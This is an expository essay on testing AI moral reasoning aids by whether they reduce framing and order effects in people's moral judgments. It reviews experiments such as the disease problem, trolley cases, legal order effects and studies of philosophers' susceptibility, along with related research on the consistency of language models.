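# Framing and order effects as a test of AI aids to moral reasoning

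## What the test measures and why it needs no answer key

A moral reasoning aid is an AI system that a person consults while forming a moral judgment, whether it gives advice or only asks questions. General-purpose chatbots already serve this purpose. Studies cited in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) find that people increasingly discuss personal and moral decisions with chatbots, and that many say they follow the advice.

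One way to test whether such an aid helps is to see whether it reduces two weaknesses of human judgment that psychologists have studied for decades. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same options in different words, such as lives saved or lives lost. An order effect is a change in someone's judgment of a case caused by which case they judged before it. Neither the wording nor the order ought to matter, so researchers can give the aid to some people and not others, and compare how much each group's judgments shift when only the wording or the order changes.

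The test is indirect because moral questions never resolve the way forecasts do, and they have no agreed list of correct verdicts to grade answers against. A forecasting aid is easy to grade once the outcomes are known. The Brier score (the squared gap between the user's probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts) shows how far off the user was.

Popular opinion is a poor substitute for an answer key. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare the case with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise a deeper worry in *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They argue that reasonable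 people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Getting a single "true" answer from a divided crowd requires aggregating its answers, but different methods give different results, and nothing settles which method to use.

### The disease problem and the trolley cases

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One question described an unusual disease that threatened to kill 600 people and asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people who answered, 72% chose Program A, the certain option.

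A second group of 155 read the same story with the programmes reworded. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Program C has the same outcome as Program A, with 200 people living and 400 dying, but only 22% of the second group chose Program C.

Each group saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, a drop from 72% to 22% means that at least half of the people would have chosen differently under the other wording. The true share could be larger, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, criticise an earlier review for treating the gap between groups as the exact share of people whose judgment the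 frame had changed.

The standard material for testing order effects is the trolley problem, a family of cases in which an act saves five people but kills one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, used three versions with a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone flips a switch to divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

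Philosophers often distinguish these cases using the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing that death as a side effect. The man on the sidetrack in Switch dies as a side effect, because diverting the boxcar would have saved the five even if the sidetrack had been empty. The victims in Push and Drop are means, because their bodies stop the boxcar. Drop doesn't involve pushing anyone, so comparing it with Push lets an experimenter see whether people are reacting to the principle or to the physical contact.

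Someone who rates Push worse than Switch is therefore not being inconsistent, because the doctrine supplies a reason for the difference. The test doesn't measure whether that reason is good. The rating of Switch itself should stay the same, but people judge the case more harshly when they have just judged Push or Drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers do so about as much as other academics. Because the rating of Switch moves toward the rating of the case before it, more people give the two cases the same rating (an equivalence rating) when Switch comes second. There is no correct rate of equivalence ratings, but the rate should not change with the order.

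### The argument

The reasoning that turns these effects into a test has four steps.

1. Two descriptions of a case, or two positions of a case in a sequence, differ in nothing that matters morally.
2. A person gives conflicting verdicts on them.
3. The verdicts cannot both be correct, so at least one is wrong, though we cannot say which.
4. Fewer conflicts therefore mean fewer errors of this kind, and an aid that reduces the conflicts has reduced those errors.

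The test does not use the correct verdict. Tversky and Kahneman explained why it doesn't need to with an example about mountains. If you notice that which of two peaks looks taller depends on where you stand, you can conclude that some of your impressions are mistaken "even when you have no access to the correct answer". McDonald and colleagues apply the same reasoning to moral judgments, in discussing a philosophical dispute over whether some of these judgments are justified without any supporting argument. Critics of the view that some are, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, had replied that a process that gives contrary results in equivalent frames cannot be reliable. McDonald and colleagues add that how much unreliability is too much is itself a normative question that depends on the stakes.

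Step 2 requires conflicting judgments, for instance that the certain option is the right one and that it is the wrong one. Different choices are not enough, because a person who thinks the two disease programmes equally good can pick one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake.

The argument still has some force for people who doubt that moral verdicts can be correct or incorrect, because it can rely on a person's own standards. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people generally want their preferences not to depend on the frame, though they are often unsure what to do when they find that their preferences do. Someone who accepts that Programs A and C are the same programme, and finds she has approved one and rejected the other, has fallen short of her own standards.

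A lower count of conflicts does not by itself show that a person is making fewer errors. Suppose she gives yes-or-no verdicts on 20 pairs of equivalent descriptions and contradicts herself on six. Each of those six pairs contains exactly one error. Each of the other fourteen contains either none or two, so between 6 and 34 of her 40 verdicts are mistaken. If an aid then reduces the contradictions from six to two, each of the four repaired pairs goes from one error to either none or two, depending on which way she resolved it, and the range widens to between 2 and 38. If she resolved the four pairs by tossing a coin, her expected number of errors would not change.

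Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts from the same asymmetry. If two experts take the same test and disagree, they cannot both be entirely right, but if they agree completely, their agreement does not rule out any possible score.

So the argument has two steps that need independent support. The first is the equivalence claim in step 1. Critics have long disputed whether "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" convey the same information to a reader, and if they do not, a change of verdict may be sensible. The second is the inference from fewer conflicts to better reasoning, which step 4 may suggest but does not justify. Step 4 shows only that fewer of a person's verdicts depend on wording or order. That is worth having, but she could now be reliably wrong. Tversky and Kahneman raised a version of this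 doubt in 1981, noting that a theory of rational choice based only on coherence tells people to resolve their inconsistencies but not how.

### Whose consistency

The second of these weak points matters more for aids that recommend an answer. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice changed their verdicts whether or not it came with an argument. If such an aid makes the same recommendation under both wordings and the user follows it, the user's verdicts will match and the aid will score well, even if the user hasn't thought about the case.

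Other aids only ask questions. One might ask a user who has just approved Program A how many people will die under it, and whether that changes anything. The user still makes the judgment, so any gain in consistency must come from the user's own thinking, or at least from a guess about what answer the question is meant to prompt. Equal scores for the two kinds of aid would therefore not be equal evidence of better reasoning by the user.

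This test is also easy to confuse with tests of whether the AI itself is consistent, which look similar and have a much larger literature. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, held a moral scenario fixed, varied the framing of the question, and translated the answers of three fairly small open-weight models into formal logic to detect contradictions. The models contradicted themselves in up to 78% of comparisons, depending on the scenario and on the ethical theory the researchers had told them to apply. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reworded everyday conflicts from an internet forum and found that four models were fairly robust to surface edits but highly sensitive to a change in the narrator's point of view.

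These results are about models, whereas the test of a moral reasoning aid concerns the person who uses it. A perfectly consistent model does nothing for a user who ignores it, and someone who only wants a case restated in other words might still find a model with erratic verdicts useful.

### Where the measure comes from

Software engineers have long checked programs for consistency when nobody knows the right answer. In this technique, called metamorphic testing, the tester runs a program several times on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied it to AI systems whose decisions no human can grade. They choose relations P and Q such that whenever inputs stand in relation P, the correct answers must stand in relation Q, even if those answers are unknown. When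 a model's outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. They found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when the board was rotated or mirrored, in positions where orientation makes no difference to the game. For framing effects, P is "the same case in other words" and Q is "the same verdict".

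Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so they can show whether consistency goes with accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored language models on whether their probabilities for related events were consistent with each other, and on whether their forecasts came true. The more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 on some checks. They then built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the system was optimised for, but were no more accurate. This is a problem for the test of a moral reasoning aid, because giving someone an aid is more like adjusting a model's forecasts than comparing different forecasters. Consistency may be a fair sign of good judgment in people who reach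 it on their own, but a much weaker sign in people who have been pushed toward it.

Something similar has happened with moral questions. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model (about 8 billion parameters) to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels. Reversing the order of the options flipped its verdict in 14.3% of highly ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable, a task with a reference answer, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This was only one model, and the result may not carry over to people, but it is a clear case where step 4 holds and the hoped-for conclusion fails.

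Snoswell and colleagues make the fullest case for consistency as a standard in ethics. Of the 69 papers they surveyed on the moral competence of language models, 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference answer and 41% checked consistency. They ask the field to move away from ground truth and toward reasonableness and consistency. Their reasonable agent keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats morally similar situations alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. They value these qualities because other people can predict such an agent and cooperate with it. Consistency is one of four requirements here, so it has a smaller role than it would as the only score.

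Other tests that need no answer key grade the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (2025) provides more than 23,000 human-written rubrics for 1,000 moral scenarios. Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare pairs of answers on five abilities, including spotting the morally relevant features of a case and noticing missing information. Both methods assess the quality of reasoning more fully than a count of conflicts can. But both rely on people's opinions of what good moral reasoning looks like, and those opinions differ. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, an average of 72% of raters sided with the majority on each comparison.

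All of these proposals concern models, including models that act as moral advisers. No published proposal appears to apply consistency checks to people who judge with an AI's help. The measure takes its paired cases from moral psychology, its method of checking answers without a key from model evaluation, and its experimental design from debiasing research. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used this design when they randomly assigned half of their participants to a condition with a 15-second delay before each answer and an instruction to consider other ways of describing the case, then compared the size of the framing and order effects in the two halves. A trial of a moral reasoning aid uses the same design but replaces the delay and instruction with the aid.

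## How far order and wording move moral judgments, including philosophers'

The disease problem became famous partly because its framing effect is so large. Most framing effects on moral judgment are smaller, and their size matters because an aid can only reduce an effect that exists. McDonald and colleagues gathered 109 published articles in which researchers described the same moral choice in both positive and negative terms. They reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants.

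### The average effect of wording

The experiments used different scales, so McDonald and colleagues converted each result to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. A one-point shift therefore gives a larger d when most answers are close together than when they range over the whole scale. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

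In the experiments where each person saw only one wording, the average d was 0.50. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, that is roughly the difference between 61% and 39% choosing one of them. By the same conversion, the drop from 72% to 22% in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment is a d of about 1.2.

Later experiments with the unmodified disease problem found an average framing effect of 0.55, against 0.46 for all other cases. The effect was 0.51 when human lives were at stake and 0.43 when they were not, a small difference that could be chance. Students were about as susceptible as other people, and online experiments gave nearly the same average as laboratory ones. Results still varied a good deal between experiments, and sampling error accounts for only about a fifth of that variation.

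The average of 0.50 is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Small studies give noisy estimates, which should fall above and below the true value about equally often. But McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects, and a suspicious row of results along the conventional threshold for statistical significance. They used a standard procedure to estimate how many studies were missing and added 93 hypothetical results, which lowered the average to 0.22. In a choice that splits people evenly overall, that is roughly the difference between 55% choosing an option under one framing and 45% under the other. This correction is partly guesswork, since small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, such as more carefully chosen materials. McDonald and colleagues put the true effect somewhere between a quarter and half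 of a standard deviation.

### How reliable that makes moral judgment

In 2016 the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton reviewed a smaller set of studies and concluded that moral intuitions are fairly reliable. According to McDonald and colleagues, she saw that the proportion of people giving a particular verdict differed by about 20 percentage points between wordings, and inferred that about 80% of people's intuitions don't change with the frame. They reply that she left out many published studies and misinterpreted the difference.

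Their second complaint is correct, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out, as they could in the disease problem. If 60% of people choose an option under one wording and 40% under the other, at least 20% are sensitive to the wording. In principle everyone could be, with 60% switching in the expected direction and 40% in the opposite one. Nobody thinks the true share is near that extreme, but comparing separate groups cannot establish what it is, or whether most people shift slightly or a few shift a lot. That requires experiments in which the same person judges both versions, and only 19 of the 109 articles had used that design.

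However, the two sides disagree less about the numbers than about the conclusion. In an evenly split choice, an effect of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points, almost the same as Demaree-Cotton's, and the corrected estimate corresponds to a gap of about 10 points. If the correction is right, the evidence supports her view more strongly than the figures she relied on, even though McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral judgments are less reliable than she suggests.

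The remaining disagreement is over how much reliability is enough. An 80% chance that rewording would not change a verdict may be good enough for a casual opinion about a minor matter. It is less reassuring for an argument that relies on three such verdicts, because the chance that all three would stay the same is only about 51% if the verdicts are independent. Framing is also only one of the irrelevant influences on moral judgment, and McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effects of several such influences would add up, or even multiply.

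### Why Switch moves and Push barely does

In trolley cases, people judge Switch much more harshly after Push than when Switch comes first, but their judgment of Push hardly depends on whether they have already seen Switch. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed this pattern in the results of earlier studies. In one of them, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they judged that case first, and 78% when they had just judged Push. In one order 46% accepted pushing the man, and in the other 48% did.

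Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to make the effect as strong as possible. They arranged five cases in a chain from Push to Switch, with small changes from each case to the next. In every case, a runaway train threatened three workers, and someone could save them only by causing another person's death. Fifty participants at the University of Göttingen rated from 1 to 6 whether the act should be done. Half saw the cases in order from Push to Switch, and half saw them in reverse.

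Push received an average rating of 2.16 in both orders. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first, and 17 of 25 people approved of it. When it came last, it averaged 2.68, and 17 of 25 disapproved. Disapproval carried over from case to case more often than approval did. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three approved of Switch when they reached it. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved of Push when they reached it.

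Fifty people are too few to show that Push never moves. The much larger 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that it does, a little. They asked about 1,400 academics to rate two cases each on their seven-point scale, where a higher number means morally worse:

| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | Size of the shift (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
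| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Judgments of each case shift toward judgments of the case before it, but the shift is about three times as large for Switch as for Push. The shift for Switch is also larger than the average effect of wording in the meta-analysis, even before that average is corrected.

### Competing explanations

One explanation involves emotion. Brain-imaging work by Joshua Greene and others suggests that cases like Push engage emotional processing more than cases like Switch. Lanteri and colleagues proposed that the reaction to Push is strong enough to resist outside influence and, once aroused, affects the judgments that follow.

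Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tested the second half of that proposal. Before judging Switch, some participants read an upsetting story about either incest between siblings or a couple who let their baby go hungry while raising a virtual child in an online game. Neither story affected the ratings of Switch, but putting Push first lowered the average from 4.02 to 3.28 on the six-point scale. Another experiment varied how many people the push would save, and when it saved nobody, Switch kept nearly its usual rating. Shoving a man to his death for no reason is presumably at least as upsetting as doing it to save three people, so upset alone can't explain the effect. The first case apparently has to involve a trade of lives, as Switch does.

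Another possibility is that Push makes people think of a principle. We usually feel obliged to give reasons for forbidding something, but not for allowing it. Someone who condemns Push may therefore tell herself that one must not kill an innocent person, notice that Switch also involves killing an innocent person, and condemn that too. Someone who starts with Switch approves, feels no need to explain why, and so has no principle to apply to Push.

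Wiegmann and Okan tried to make people's verdicts on Switch affect their verdicts on later cases. They had people justify their verdict on Switch before moving on, which changed nothing. They also added a case before Switch, in which one train threatens one person, another threatens three, and there is time to stop only one train. Almost anyone would save the three, and the researchers hoped people would then apply the principle of saving the greater number to the later cases. They found no sign of this. The explanation that principles carry over from one case to the next can hold only if "do not kill" influences people more strongly than "save the greater number", which Wiegmann and Okan allow may be true.

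In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) attribute the asymmetry to a difference in causal structure that the doctrine of double effect also relies on. In Switch, the rescue and the death are separate results of diverting the train, so a reader can focus on either one and pay less attention to the other. In Push, the rescue happens only through the man's death, so a reader can picture the killing without the rescue but not the rescue without the killing.

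People who read Push first have the killing in mind, and they can also focus on the death in Switch, because a separate path leads to it from the act. People who read Switch first are thinking about the rescue, but they can't focus on the rescue alone in Push, because there it happens only through the killing. Wiegmann and Waldmann add that the order effect also requires the usual verdicts on the two cases to differ substantially, since otherwise one verdict has little room to shift the other.

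This account predicts that reading Push first should not make people judge the following case more harshly. Three people are standing on a track, and their bodies would stop the train before it reached a fourth person further along. Pushing the three off the track saves them but dooms the fourth. Because the death follows from the rescue, the reader cannot trace a path to the death that leaves the rescue out. If condemnation simply spread from worse cases to better ones, Push should make people judge this case more harshly too. It is less clear how the account explains why the version of Push that saves nobody left judgments of Switch unchanged, since that version also draws attention to a killing. Perhaps people must see the two cases as comparable before any attention carries over.

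The simplest explanation, that people want to be consistent, accounts for the change in verdicts on Switch but not for the effect's asymmetry. On this account, people who have condemned Push feel they ought to condemn Switch too, because it also sacrifices one person to save several. But as Wiegmann and Waldmann point out, this doesn't explain why people show no such wish for consistency when the order is reversed. Verdicts on Push may simply be firmer, but then whatever makes them firm would explain most of the effect.

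### The same effect in legal cases

Trolley cases are strange, so an effect found mainly with them might tell us little about ordinary moral decisions. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, looked for order effects in life-or-death legal cases across five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople. Participants in each study decided two cases, one that most people approve of when they see it alone and one that most people disapprove of, and the researchers varied which came first. The studies covered civil and criminal law, and decisions by individuals and by groups.

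In the first study, 199 people acted as the judge in a court application concerning a hospital patient who wanted to end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others. In one version he had multiple sclerosis, and in the other he had long-term depression. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 61 of 98 people granted the application, compared with 39 of 101 when it came second. The case's average acceptability, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 57.9 when it came first and 43.4 when it came second. The depression case averaged 32.8 when it came first and 27.2 when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. As in the trolley cases, the more acceptable case was rated closer to the less acceptable one when it came second.

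The second study, by Troop and Lagnado, did not fit the pattern. It adapted a Victorian case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. In the less acceptable version, a captain and his mate secretly decide to kill the sleeping apprentice. In the more acceptable one, all three men draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. Participants acted as jurors and rated how reasonable it was for the accused to argue that circumstances had forced them to kill.

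This time order affected the less acceptable case, which participants judged more harshly after seeing the more acceptable one. The average rating for killing the apprentice was 51.5 out of 100 when that case came first and 36.2 when it followed the drawing of lots. Guilty verdicts rose from 73 of 103 to 81 of 99, though that increase fell just short of statistical significance. Judgments of the captain's case stayed roughly the same.

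A wish for consistency should bring verdicts closer together, so it cannot explain this result. Troop and Lagnado considered whether the first case draws attention to something people would otherwise overlook in the second. For example, a juror who has just read about a fair lottery might notice that the apprentice was not given one. This kind of explanation fits the results better because it allows judgments of one case to shift in either direction while judgments of the other stay the same. But when Troop and Lagnado tried to make the supposedly overlooked information stand out by other means, they could not produce the same effect. The order effect appeared in both areas of law, but its cause is still unsettled.

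After the shipwreck study, 61% of participants said that their first decision had not affected their second. This suggests that people's own reports are a poor way to find out whether order influenced them, although many of these participants may have been right, since an average shift doesn't mean that everyone shifted. Asked to choose between two principles, 88% preferred to decide each case on its own merits rather than treat similar cases the same.

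### Philosophers in 2012

Philosophers might be expected to resist these effects better than most people, because they think about such cases for a living. Those who rely on intuitions about imaginary cases have often defended the practice this way, arguing that experiments with members of the public are no more relevant to philosophy than a novice's mistakes are to chess. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less influenced by irrelevant factors.

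Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. They used three types of paired cases: trolley cases, cases that contrast harming with failing to help (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person, or not offering one's own), and cases of moral luck, in which the same conduct has different results (two people drive drunk, but only one kills somebody). The order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

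Participants also answered a question at the end that tested whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

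This was arguably more damaging than the order effect itself. A philosopher might admit that her reaction to a particular case is fickle and still trust a principle she has considered for years. But by the time these philosophers answered, they had all seen the same cases, and most of them knew the doctrine well. Schwitzgebel's interpretation was that the order of the cases had influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they had then picked a principle that made those verdicts look reasonable.

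A reader asked Schwitzgebel whether telling philosophers about the order effect would reduce it. He didn't know. He thought a warning might well help, but it might also strengthen their wish to be consistent and so make the effect larger. A moral reasoning aid might give a similar warning.

### Philosophers in 2015

For their second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose cases that most philosophers would recognise, to give expertise its best chance of reducing these effects. They emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, leaving out those they had contacted before. The final sample was 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialised in ethics. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random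 order, and then two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people who will die. Half were told to reflect and were given an enforced delay, but this reduced neither the order effects nor the framing effects.

The order of the trolley cases changed how often people gave them the same rating. Among all respondents, including philosophers, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Order effects were slightly smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

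In the framing problems, wording had a large effect on answers to the first problem each person saw. Among philosophers, 79% favored the risky option when the problem described how many people would die, compared with 32% when it described how many would be saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap of 47 percentage points was, if anything, wider than the others' 40, but the difference could easily be chance. Converted to d, both effects exceed 1, about twice the average for moral framing effects.

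On the second problem, which always had the opposite wording from the first, preferences for the risky option were closer to 50% under both wordings. The reported odds ratios imply that roughly 60% chose it under either wording, so the gap between the wordings nearly disappeared. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count this change as an order effect too, and philosophers showed it as strongly as anyone else.

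Knowing the material did not help either. Most of the philosophers (77%) were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, and 20% claimed expertise on exactly these issues. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than the remaining philosophers. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated the two trolley cases equivalently when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, while the rest of the philosophers moved only from 42% to 52%. The specialists showed no sign of being less affected by order, but these results don't establish that they were more affected, because the difference between the two shifts was not significant (p = 0.06), only 99 specialists gave usable answers, and this was one of many comparisons.

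Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which the framing of the disease problem influenced intelligence analysts more than college students. They also cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on a short set of mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, so philosophical training may go along with good general reasoning without reducing framing and order effects.

### What did not replicate

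The striking result about principles did not replicate in 2015. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect when Switch had come first and 62% when Push or Drop had, a small difference in the wrong direction. Other academics were also less likely to endorse the doctrine when they saw Switch first (51% against 58%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they cannot explain this result among the other academics, although they had also found it in 2012.

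The 2015 paper gives some reasons for caution about its failure to reproduce the 2012 effect. Its questionnaire put the framing problems between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine of double effect, left out the moral luck cases that had apparently strengthened the earlier effect, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones and had not heard of the earlier research. They endorsed the doctrine at rates of 55% and 54% in the two orders, but with so few people the data are compatible with a real difference as large as the one in 2012. The 2015 study therefore doesn't refute the earlier finding, though it leaves much less reason to rely on it.

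Endorsement of principles did shift in other ways. Philosophers who had judged Drop were more likely than those who had judged Push to say that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them impersonally (32% against 22%). Among the other academics, 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after Push and 50% after Drop, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. These results are consistent with people sometimes choosing principles to suit verdicts they have already given, but the pattern varies by group and by principle. Only the effects on verdicts about cases have held up.

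### Replies in defence of expertise

The philosopher Regina Rini found the 2012 results puzzling rather than damning. An expert who has taught a case for years can remember her earlier answer, and that memory should not depend on which case came first. Rini reasoned that if philosophers showed order effects, many of them were probably not reporting settled views. Some may never have formed an opinion on the case, or may reject the questionnaire's forced choice between "good" and "bad". Others may know that their reactions vary. Neither group is a problem for philosophy, so long as its members don't claim that their intuitions are especially reliable.

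The 2015 questions about stability were partly a response to Rini's argument, and the philosophers who claimed stable opinions did no better. She was not convinced, because admitting to an unstable professional opinion is embarrassing and some people will falsely claim stability on a questionnaire. She would rather test people who use a particular intuition in their own work and believe that it is reliable. Nobody seems to have run that study, and there may be too few such people to test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, would have rated Push and Switch the same in one order and differently in the other. They say only that they have not found a level of expertise that protects against these effects.

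Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have objected that order effects also occur in perception, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single order effect discredits a whole source of evidence. It does not settle how large or how common the effects are in moral judgment, and they are substantial for trolley cases at least.

### Which effects reach philosophers

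More recently, researchers have moved from testing whether philosophers are immune to testing which effects influence them. Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and collaborators including Karina Meyer have identified several more that do, including the influence of irrelevant options, where adding an option changes how people judge the original ones. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a preregistered online study of five framing effects in which moral philosophers and laypeople judged the same five scenarios.

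One scenario resembled Switch. A man on a pier can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman who is in the way. Half the participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". The other half rated the same claim with an ending about the fisherman being killed. Another scenario was a version of the disease problem. The rest tested whether people treat the same loss differently depending on the mental account they charge it to, whether adding an inferior option makes one of the others look better, and whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves.

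Taken together, the five manipulations influenced both laypeople and philosophers. The effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem produced the largest effect, and it was the only scenario whose effect on philosophers met the usual strict standard. The saved-or-killed wording of the shark case affected laypeople but had little effect on philosophers.

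Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a genuine advantage for the experts, but the evidence for it is fragile. Wiegmann acknowledged in the discussion below the article that the result for the shark case would not be significant after correcting for the number of scenarios tested, although he would bet on a successful replication. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. To show that, the difference between the two effects must itself be statistically significant.

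The study also weakened one piece of evidence that framing affects philosophers' moral judgments. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had reported that philosophers and other people both judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine themselves or someone else performing it, but in opposite directions. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, despite a large sample, and they note that another replication attempt had also failed.

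*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They may be right, since moral expertise could consist of knowing the arguments or noticing what a hasty person would miss, and the framing and order experiments measure neither. Those experiments suggest at most that training protects against some effects of irrelevant wording and order but not others. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone.

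## When a change of wording or order is morally irrelevant

A framing or order effect counts as an error only if the change in wording or order is morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives a clear example of an irrelevant change. Someone who judges it wrong to turn a trolley is committed to the same verdict when the story is told in a Scottish accent. Demaree-Cotton thinks the choice between "kill" and "save" is as irrelevant as the accent. Critics of framing research doubt this, and others have raised a similar objection about the order of cases.

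### Information in the wording

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people may naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". We often use numbers this way. Someone who says a will needs two witnesses doesn't mean that a third would invalidate it.

On Mandel's reading, Program A saves 200 people or more, while Program B saves 200 on average, so A is at least as good as B. Under Program C 400 or more people die, while under Program D 400 die on average, so D is at least as good as C. A reader who wants as many survivors as possible could choose A in one version and D in the other, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did, without contradicting herself.

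Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that if people understand the two wordings differently, the same wording should have the same effect wherever it appears in the questionnaire. In their 2015 study, the gap between answers to the two wordings was wide on the first problem and nearly gone on the second. They also expected experts to show a smaller effect, because experts presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. Of the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects, compared with 24% of the other academics, but familiarity did not reduce the effect.

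The reply about the second problem is weaker than it looks. The two problems described different disasters, a disease expected to kill 800 people and a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600, with one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. Someone who has just read about deaths may be more likely to work out how many people will die when a programme saves 200, and so treat the numbers as exact. The result for experts is harder for Mandel to explain. An experimenter can rule out his reading by writing "exactly 200 people will be saved".

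That would not answer Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, whom McDonald and colleagues list among those who dispute that frames are equivalent. Sher and McKenzie argue that a speaker's choice between two wordings can carry information even when both state the same facts. People tend to call a glass half empty if it was recently full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it. Similarly, an official who talks about the lives a programme will save probably thinks well of it, so a listener who trusts the official has some reason to favour it.

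In an experiment, inferring the writer's opinion from the wording would be reasonable but mistaken, because chance decides which wording each person sees. Sher and McKenzie's account explains why the effect fades on the second problem as well as any other does, since a questionnaire that mentions survivors in one problem and deaths in the next gives little hint of its writer's opinion. The philosophers' results are again hard to explain this way, because the wording swayed even those who know this research and so know that experimenters vary the wording on purpose.

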